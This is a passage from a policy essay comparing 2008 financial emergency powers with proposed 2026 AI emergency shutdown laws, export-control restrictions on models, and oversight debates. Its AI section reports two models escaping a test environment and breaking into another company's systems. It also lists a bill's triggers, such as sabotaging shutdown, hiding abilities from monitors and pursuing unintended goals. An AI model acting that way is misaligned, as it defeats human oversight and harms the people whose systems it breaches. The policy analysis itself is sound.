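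Gordon and Muller's evidence includes the VIX index, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing. It closed at about 31 on the day of Lehman's bankruptcy, rose to 36 as officials spoke publicly about the danger, and jumped to 48 when the House rejected TARP. But it peaked at 80 on 20 November, seven weeks after the law passed, when investors feared for Citigroup. The request to Congress can therefore explain only part of the fear. Gordon and Muller say their argument does not depend on measuring the request's effect, because TARP might have failed altogether.

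They also expect legislators to write better laws outside a panic. The Treasury's draft of September 2008 covered only mortgage assets, and they call it a "fortuitous accident" that Congress widened the draft enough to allow share purchases. But legislators may not be interested in bank failures when times are calm, and just after a crisis they may be too angry to give more power to the officials who rescue bankers.

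Gordon and Muller (2012), in *Confronting Financial Crisis*, propose a standing fund of $1 trillion, about 7% of US output at the time. The Treasury could use it to put capital into financial firms, but only if the Fed and the FDIC agreed there was a genuine emergency. Large financial firms, including hedge funds, would pay in $250 billion over 20 years, with riskier firms paying more. The Treasury would lend the rest when needed and recover any losses from the same firms.

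Gordon and Muller hope that firms sharing the cost would warn regulators about one another's risks. I doubt this would work well in a boom, because their account of 2008 describes many firms holding similar assets, and a bank has little reason to report a rival for risks it is also taking.

In *Last Resort*, the law professor Eric Posner argues that the government repeatedly broke the law in 2008 because it lacked the powers it needed, but that it acted in the public interest. He wants a lender of last resort with clear authority to help both banks and other firms. In a passage quoted in Howard Davies's review of the book, Posner concedes that abolishing the fire brigade would encourage people to prevent fires, but argues that not every fire is due to carelessness and that fires spread to the neighbours.

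Wachtel (2018), reviewing Posner's book for the IMF's magazine, writes that Posner's ideal lender could extend credit, inject capital and give orders to firms. Wachtel doubts that any legislature would give an independent agency so much power. If he is right, the best argument for standing authority may depend on powers that no legislature would grant.

### The case against it

The usual economic objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Gordon and Muller think this is manageable for a single firm, because regulators could still let it fail. They admit that a fund might encourage risk-taking by investors who spread their money across many firms and count on the government to protect the whole system. But they point out that the Fed's emergency lending power had gone unused for some seventy years before 2008, so banks can hardly have been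 relying on it. That reply is weaker now that creditors have seen the Fed use that power.

Suppose standing authority reduces the damage from each crisis by a fraction *s* but, through moral hazard, makes crises more frequent by a fraction *m*. Total long-run damage then falls only if (1 + *m*) × (1 − *s*) is less than 1. A 25% increase in the frequency of crises would cancel a 20% cut in the damage from each, and a doubling would cancel a 50% cut.

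The relevant *m* is how much standing authority changes what creditors expect. Creditors who believe Congress will eventually approve a rescue have little more reason to be careful than creditors who know the power already exists. Withholding the power would then mostly delay the rescue. Before 2008, creditors might reasonably have doubted that Congress would pay, but that doubt is harder to justify after TARP.

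Officials may also use a broad power for purposes Congress did not intend, as the Bush administration did when it lent TARP money to carmakers. A vote during the crisis at least lets members set conditions for that particular emergency.

The political scientist Philip Wallach (2015) argues in *Democratically accountable adhocracy* that officials neglected public consent in 2008 because they thought success would justify the rescue. By early 2010, 60% of Americans disapproved of aid to banks and 32% approved. Wallach thinks that if Europe's debt crisis had spread to the United States that year, a second round of rescues might have been politically impossible.

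Yet a vote in Congress does not guarantee public consent. People cared more about results and fairness than about legal authority. They hated TARP even though Congress had approved it. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds without a vote and on a doubtful legal basis, but Wallach explains, in Brookings' account of his book, that the guarantee never became a major scandal because it worked and cost taxpayers nothing.

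The vote on TARP did provide oversight, through a special inspector general and a congressional panel. Both criticized the Treasury harshly, but neither found serious self-dealing. Wallach thinks their failure to find a scandal helped the programme's reputation more than praise would have.

### What Congress changed after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created the resolution authority over large financial firms that Paulson and Bernanke had discussed two years earlier. The procedure is called orderly liquidation:

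1. The boards of the Fed and the FDIC each recommend a takeover by a two-thirds vote. For a securities dealer, the SEC votes instead of the FDIC.
2. The Treasury secretary consults the president and decides whether the firm is failing and whether its bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Dodd Frank Update reports that regulators call this joint decision the "three keys process".
3. If the firm's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision on narrow grounds.
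4. The FDIC takes control, removes the managers responsible for the failure, and can move sound parts of the business to a temporary bridge company.
5. To keep those parts running, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. Despite its name, the fund contains no money collected in advance.
6. The FDIC sells or winds down the firm. Shareholders and unsecured creditors take the losses, and if the sales do not repay the Treasury, the FDIC charges other large financial firms.

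This would have given officials a third choice for Lehman besides a loan or bankruptcy. But Congress also removed most of the powers that officials had used to keep firms open:

| Power used in 2008 | What happened to it | What officials have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fed loans to one failing firm, such as AIG | Congress banned them in 2010 | Lending programmes open to a broad group of solvent firms, with the Treasury's approval |
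| FDIC guarantees of new debt across the banking system | Congress took away the FDIC's power to start them alone | A request to Congress, which must approve the programme and its maximum size |
| Treasury guarantees for money market funds | Congress banned them in October 2008, in the law that created TARP | No direct replacement |
| Purchases of bank shares under TARP | The power expired in October 2010 | No direct replacement |

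Gordon and Muller test the new procedure's borrowing limits on AIG. In the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of a firm's assets. AIG had about $1.1 trillion, so the limit would have been $110 billion, enough to cover the Fed's first loan of $85 billion. After that, the FDIC can borrow up to 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. To borrow the $185 billion that the government eventually committed to AIG, it would have needed about $205 billion of such assets. AIG had roughly $300 billion on its books, but nobody knows what those assets would have sold for in the autumn of 2008.

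Gordon and Muller's larger objection is that a procedure for closing one firm could make a general panic worse. Suppose an investor has lent $10 to each of ten banks, and creditors of a closed bank lose 30%. If one bank fails, the investor loses $3 out of $100. If the government can help banks only by closing them, and all ten need help, the loss is $30. An investor who fears that outcome should stop lending to every bank at the first sign of trouble. Their calculation assumes that Congress would not step in, but Congress has done so in both of the large crises since 2007.

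Others thought the new procedure was too generous. In the U.S. Treasury's *OLA Report* (2018), Trump administration officials complained that it gave the government too much unchecked discretion and that officials could misuse it to bail out creditors. They recommended changing the procedure rather than abolishing it. *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (Gnanarajah and Perkins, 2018) notes that nobody had yet used it.

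In 2019 the law professor Kathryn Judge proposed giving the Treasury a standing power to guarantee firms' debts for a limited time. *Emergency Guarantee Authority* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), a response to the proposal, expressed doubt that Dodd-Frank's restrictions would survive a full crisis. Ten months later Congress suspended two of the restrictions on guarantees.

### March 2020

When Covid-19 reached the United States, share prices fell faster than they had in 2008. The S&P 500 lost 12% on 16 March 2020, and by 23 March it was 34% below its February peak.

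The Fed still had its power to lend through broad programmes, and it used that power before Congress acted. The law firm White & Case dates the programmes for commercial paper and securities dealers to 17 March 2020, and the one for money market funds to 18 March. The Treasury could not guarantee the money market funds, but officials found a way to do much the same thing. The Fed lent to banks that bought assets from the funds, and the Treasury put $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund behind the loans. Wallach had pointed out five years earlier that Congress had prohibited only the exact manoeuvre used in 2008.

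Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, a relief bill for the whole economy, on 19 March. It stalled on 22 March, when the vote on a procedural motion that needed 60 votes tied 47–47. Three days later the Senate passed the bill 96–0. The House approved it by voice vote on 27 March, and President Trump signed it that day.

The CARES Act put $500 billion into the Exchange Stabilization Fund (Tang, Webel and Wilhelm, *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV*, 2020). Most of it could absorb losses on Fed lending programmes. Congress also lifted the ban on guaranteeing money market funds during the emergency (House Financial Services Committee Republicans, *Key Financial Services Provisions in the CARES Act Text Released Sunday*, 2020).

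The change to the FDIC's powers is the most relevant to 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The CARES Act (P.L. 116-136) Section 4008* explains that Congress approved in advance an FDIC guarantee programme of any size, until 31 December 2020, and let it cover deposits that earn no interest, such as the accounts businesses use to pay wages. No large American bank was then close to failure, and the FDIC never used the power. Congress therefore authorised a very large bank guarantee based on a forecast, although the wider economic disaster was already obvious.

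The bill became law in eight days, which is good evidence that Congress can act quickly. But the politics were much easier than in 2008. The public didn't blame bankers for the crisis, businesses had closed in every district, and the bill sent money directly to households. A request to save banks from their own mortgage losses would have had none of these advantages.

It is harder to say how much the markets needed the new law. Share prices began to recover on 24 March, the day after the Fed announced that it would support corporate bonds and three days before the bill became law. But investors already expected Congress to pass it.

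### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology companies and had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Thursday 9 March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000, so many companies did not know whether they could pay their staff. On Sunday regulators also closed Signature Bank of New York, which had $110 billion of assets.

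The government had three days to respond, and it used powers already in law. After unanimous votes by the boards of the Fed and the FDIC, each of which needed a two-thirds majority, it invoked the systemic risk exception to protect depositors above the insurance limit, but not shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) reproduces Sunday's announcement that all depositors at both banks would be repaid and that Silicon Valley Bank's customers could withdraw their money on Monday morning.

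The Fed announced a new lending programme the same evening, as Sidley's *Federal Banking Regulators Announce Full Deposit Insurance Coverage of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes. The programme relied on section 13(3) and let any eligible bank borrow for up to a year. The Fed valued the bonds it took as collateral at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for only $85. This let banks meet withdrawals without selling bonds at a loss, though the bond in this example would still be worth only $85.

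Congress could not have done this over a weekend. Even the CARES Act took eight days, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in less than two. Officials can protect depositors in a run that fast only if they already have the authority to act.

But the U.S. Code bars the FDIC from using the exception to guarantee debts across the banking system, so officials could promise full repayment only at the two banks that had failed. Depositors elsewhere had to guess whether they would get the same treatment. First Republic, which was larger than Signature, kept losing deposits and failed on 1 May.

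The rescue also strengthened the case against standing authority. Companies that had left millions of dollars in a risky bank lost nothing, so others have less reason to check where they keep their money. The law makes banks cover the cost through a special charge, as Mondaq's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* explains, so taxpayers did not pay directly. Careful banks therefore paid to protect the customers of careless ones, at a cost the FDIC put at about $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* lists the hearings, several bills and calls from President Biden for new legislation that followed.

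### New uses and new risks in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. These are digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem for a fixed sum, usually $1, so holders can run on them much as savers ran on money market funds in 2008. Issuers must back the tokens with cash, short-term government debt and similar assets. If an issuer fails, holders are repaid before its other creditors, but they have no federal insurance. Congress tried to make a run less likely but did not create a power to guarantee the tokens if one happens.

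The Treasury has also found a new use for the Exchange Stabilization Fund. In October 2025, without a vote in Congress, it used the fund to offer Argentina's central bank a $20 billion currency swap, and bought Argentine pesos. Several Democratic senators introduced a bill to stop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that Argentina had repaid what it had drawn. The episode shows how broadly a Treasury secretary can use a standing fund whose purpose is loosely worded.

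### Designs between the two

Most emergency powers in American law already combine standing authority with some kind of check:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The guarantees in the CARES Act, until the end of 2020 | The power may lapse just before officials need it |
| Joint sign-off | The systemic risk exception | Agencies can delay one another, or share the same mistake |
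| Spending cap | TARP's $700 billion | A cap that looks too low may encourage creditors to leave |
| Vote in Congress | FDIC debt guarantees since 2010 | Officials must make a public request in mid-panic |
| Review afterwards | TARP's special inspector general | It cannot undo a bad rescue |

An expiry date makes a broad power easier to accept, and it can force a legislature to write a better law, as it did in Britain in 2009. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Guarantor of Last Resort* (2019) describes Judge's proposal for temporary Treasury guarantees. The Treasury could protect even a firm that might be insolvent, which the Fed's lending rules make difficult, and so stop the run while officials worked out which firms to close.

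Wallach combines several of these checks in what he calls an "accountable slush fund", an idea that Bernanke also supports. The Treasury secretary could spend a fixed sum almost freely in the first weeks of a declared emergency. The Treasury would have to report every use immediately, Congress could vote quickly to stop payments, and a secretary who misused the money could face a fine or impeachment. Refilling the fund would probably take a new law. Wallach relies on a firm spending limit and later punishment because he accepts that nobody can write detailed rules for an unknown crisis.

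The rule for votes in Congress may matter more than any of these details. Gordon and Muller trace how it changed as Congress wrote Dodd-Frank. Under one Senate committee's version, an FDIC guarantee requested by the president would go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against it within five days. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to block the guarantee. The final law instead requires a majority in both chambers to approve one.

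The House vote of 29 September 2008 shows how large the difference is:

| Rule | What opponents need to block a rescue | Result with 205 in favour and 228 against |
|---|---|---|
| Congress must approve | A majority in either chamber | Blocked |
| Congress must disapprove, and the president can veto | Two-thirds of both chambers, or 289 of the 433 House members who voted | Goes ahead |

Members might have voted differently under the other rule. Many wanted the rescue to pass without their support, and this rule would have let them vote no without stopping it. It would also have let a president commit hundreds of billions of dollars against the wishes of most of the House. Less than two years after Lehman failed, senators considered this version and instead chose the one that requires Congress to approve.

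## What does 2008 suggest about obtaining emergency powers over AI before a disaster?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several emergency powers over AI, but Congress had passed none of them. The Trump administration had used an export law to force two of the most capable AI models off the market. Officials in 2008 also relied on old laws that Congress had written for other purposes. No AI disaster on the scale of the 2008 crash has happened to test the comparison directly, so the lessons below are inferences.

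### The American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The disclosure drew attention to the bill, but Lieu already had a draft. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July.

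| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Those whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it the year before |
| What counts as an incident? | Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitors; a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend |
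| Who decides? | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| What can the secretary order? | A proportionate response, up to a full shutdown |
| Can the company object? | It can petition the secretary within 48 hours, though the order stays in force, and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

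At $20 million a day, a company with the minimum $500 million of annual revenue could defy an order for 25 days before it had paid a year's revenue in penalties, while a company with $50 billion could do so for almost seven years.

Under the AI bill, the secretary can act only after deciding that an incident has occurred. In July 2008 Paulson suggested a similar trigger for closing investment banks, "such as a bankruptcy filing". The bill allows earlier action, because a system hiding from its monitors counts as an incident even if it harms nobody.

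The bill would probably not have covered the breach that OpenAI disclosed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that a model that has escaped is no longer under test, but it would be better to settle that question before an emergency.

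In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise somebody will have to introduce it again.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a milder version in the Senate. His AI Emergency Button Act would have made developers install a shutdown mechanism but left them in control of it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes how he asked on 16 September for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul refused, but this does not show how the other 99 senators would have voted. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) reports Paul's argument that Congress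 could kill innovation by rushing to act before anyone understood the technology.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

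Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after similar complaints from other safety advocates.

The events of 2008 give some reason to worry about requiring the government to show that a disaster is imminent before it can use emergency powers. In April 2008 the Treasury thought the danger might be passing, so it could hardly have told a judge that a crash was imminent. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was still saying that they had enough capital shortly before the government took them over.

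### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both chambers.

In 2008 the executive wanted new powers but said that Congress would refuse them, whereas in 2026 some members of Congress are offering powers to an administration that has generally argued against heavy regulation of AI. The current situation is closer to the hearing of July 2008, at which Kanjorski and Campbell asked whether the Treasury needed emergency legislation and Paulson declined it. Vice President Vance has also spoken much as officials did in 2008. After a series of technology outages in November,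 which the administration attributed to separate causes, he said the government did not see a crisis coming but had to "be prepared for everything".

A dispute over state laws may also hinder emergency powers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a broader bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would have barred states from imposing some new duties on developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Federal limits on state law might win industry support for a shutdown power, but they could also lose Democratic votes. The proposal to let bankruptcy judges reduce mortgage debts divided the parties in much the same way in September 2008.

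### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no emergency law for AI. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarizes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The think tank wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also wants companies to be required to report serious incidents.

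The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in a statement on 30 November 2026 that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to Business Quarter, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. In 2008 the British government waited for Northern Rock to fail before it asked for new powers, although it had a secure majority. Emergency powers over AI may likewise depend less on a majority than on whether ministers face a decision they have to make.

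A British law would also have limited reach. Ministers could cut off users in Britain, but they could not easily make an American company shut down a model running in the United States. The 2008 Act was similarly limited in dealing with Icesave.

The EU's AI Act already contains a comparable power, though it is meant for regulating a market rather than handling an emergency. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Under Article 101, a provider that does not comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion of revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American penalty.

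### How the White House restricted models without a new law

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

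| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order creates a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on releasing advanced models. |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement on Anthropic. |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some "trusted partners" that use Mythos 5; OpenAI, at the government's request, releases GPT-5.6 only to a small approved group. |
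| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models. |
| By 8 July | The administration lifts the limits on GPT-5.6. |

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence, effective at once. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

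Both grounds fit the order poorly. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

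The House apparently thought that existing law did not cover remote access either. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that it had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such access. He still considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face.

The administration restricted OpenAI without citing any law. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked for the limits, the first time the government had made such a request before a model's release. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. When the limits ended, a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance, saying companies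 did not need any, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it may not have felt entirely free to refuse. The nine banks that met with Paulson in October 2008 were in a similar position.

The closest precedent from 2008 for the order against Anthropic is the Treasury's use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds. In both cases officials acted within days and without a vote. But the guarantee helped firms that wanted it, so hardly anyone had a reason to challenge it. The order hurt Anthropic and its customers, and one customer with employees in Canada sued 11 days later. Officials should probably expect more resistance when they stretch a law to restrict a company than when they stretch one to rescue it.

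Old laws also left gaps in both cases. In 2008, nobody found a reading of existing law that would let the Treasury buy bank shares. The export order stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company that could sort them would have had to cut off only foreigners. Such an order might not reach an unreleased model used only by American staff.

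### Where the comparison with 2008 holds

Small incidents in finance and AI have prompted proposals but have not quickly produced new powers. In August 2026 Lieu said that continuing hacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but by late November the bill had not left committee. The OpenAI breach was over before the public heard about it. Like the rescue of Bear Stearns, it alarmed members of Congress but did not require them to decide anything. The export dispute might have forced a decision if it had lasted, but Commerce ended it after 18 days.

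Public concern is also high, but here it favours new powers. Before the November election, the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for laws like Lieu's, found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, according to Giella. The result depends heavily on how the question is worded, as it did in the polls of September 2008. But an official asking to shut down a model does not need $700 billion, so voters could not object that the money rewards the people who caused the trouble.

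This makes the power easier to grant than to use. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and many of them would object to losing a tool they relied on. A member of Congress could vote for a shutdown law and later hear from angry constituents the first time it was used.

AI companies are lobbying over the details, as banks and brokers did before them. Semafor reported that they were commenting on an unpublished Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. The 1991 change to the Fed's lending powers shows that firms can help pass an emergency power they want. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac got a clause into HERA that let them refuse the Treasury's terms. AI companies may accept a shutdown power if it comes with a test that officials can seldom meet.

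AI companies have some reason to want a statute. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that has lost two products because of a government letter that gave few details might prefer a demanding law to no law.

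### Where it breaks down

Paulson's best excuse for silence was that a warning or a refusal could start a run, but that excuse does not apply to AI. A warning about an AI model may lower its maker's share price, but it does not make the model more dangerous, so officials have less reason to keep quiet.

Officials could still lose by asking too early. Hashim fears that a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a weak law would prevent 10% of the expected damage from AI, a strong law would prevent 50%, and passing the weak law would rule out the strong one. Holding out for the strong law would then be better if the chance of getting it in time were above 20%. Anyone who thinks a disaster may come soon should put that chance fairly low.

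The most important difference between 2008 and an AI disaster is time. The House could reject TARP on a Monday and pass it that Friday because the banking system survived the week. An AI system attacking hospitals or power stations might do most of its damage within hours. Chatham House (2026) recommends preparing shutdown procedures and channels between governments before a crisis, and warns that improvising everything would probably take too long.

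Suppose that a shutdown power halves the damage whenever officials have it in time, and that one AI disaster in five unfolds slowly enough for Congress to pass a law first. Waiting for the crisis would then reduce average damage by 10%, while having the power in advance would reduce it by 50%. Nobody knows what share of AI disasters would unfold that slowly, and some harms might build up over months, giving Congress several chances to vote. But if the officials' claim is also true of AI, it is much more worrying in cases where the first large failure could also be the last chance to act.

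AI also has no measure of distress that everybody accepts. In 2008 members of Congress could watch share prices fall and savers withdraw their money. Even people who disagreed about how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had were measuring it in dollars. In June 2026, after somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the government and Anthropic could not agree on what the demonstration showed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyberweapon usable, while Anthropic said it had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

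Without an agreed measure, warnings are easier to dismiss and false alarms are harder to disprove. AI companies also have most of the evidence. In 2008, examiners discovered how weak Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were only after HERA gave the Fed access to their records. By analogy, access to AI companies' records and test results may be worth obtaining before a shutdown power, or at least along with it. Lieu's bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which seems slow for an emergency.

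### Could early powers do more harm than good?

The June order is the best evidence for people who fear that emergency powers would be misused. Officials imposed it by private letter, based on disputed facts. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. The order may still have been justified, but outsiders could not tell whether it was.

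Lieu's bill would leave room for similar doubts. One cabinet member would make the decision and would only have to consult two other officials, whereas the systemic risk exception for failed banks requires several agencies to agree. The bill also defines lost control so loosely that, read literally, it could cover almost any AI system that pursues an unintended goal, even because of an ordinary malfunction. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but a company could wait some time for a court to rule on that.

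The bill may also miss the systems that matter most. It would not cover a new developer with a powerful model and little revenue, or most internal testing. A shutdown order could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded. A law that Congress writes before the first disaster may not fit the disaster that occurs, much as the Treasury's first TARP draft covered mortgage assets when banks needed capital.

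Others doubt that a switch is the right tool. Bill Gates said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that governments should require monitoring instead. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the mechanism would create the danger it is meant to prevent. A switch could attract hackers, and shutting down a model that runs essential services could itself cause an emergency. Lieu's bill would require the secretary to consider the second risk when writing the rules, and suggests moving such services to a backup system or an earlier model.

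These are good reasons for joint decisions, quick court review and an expiry date, but weaker reasons for having no law, because the administration has already restricted models without such a law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for these decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly do that. It would amend the Homeland Security Act but leave the export laws unchanged, so even if Congress passed it, the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June.
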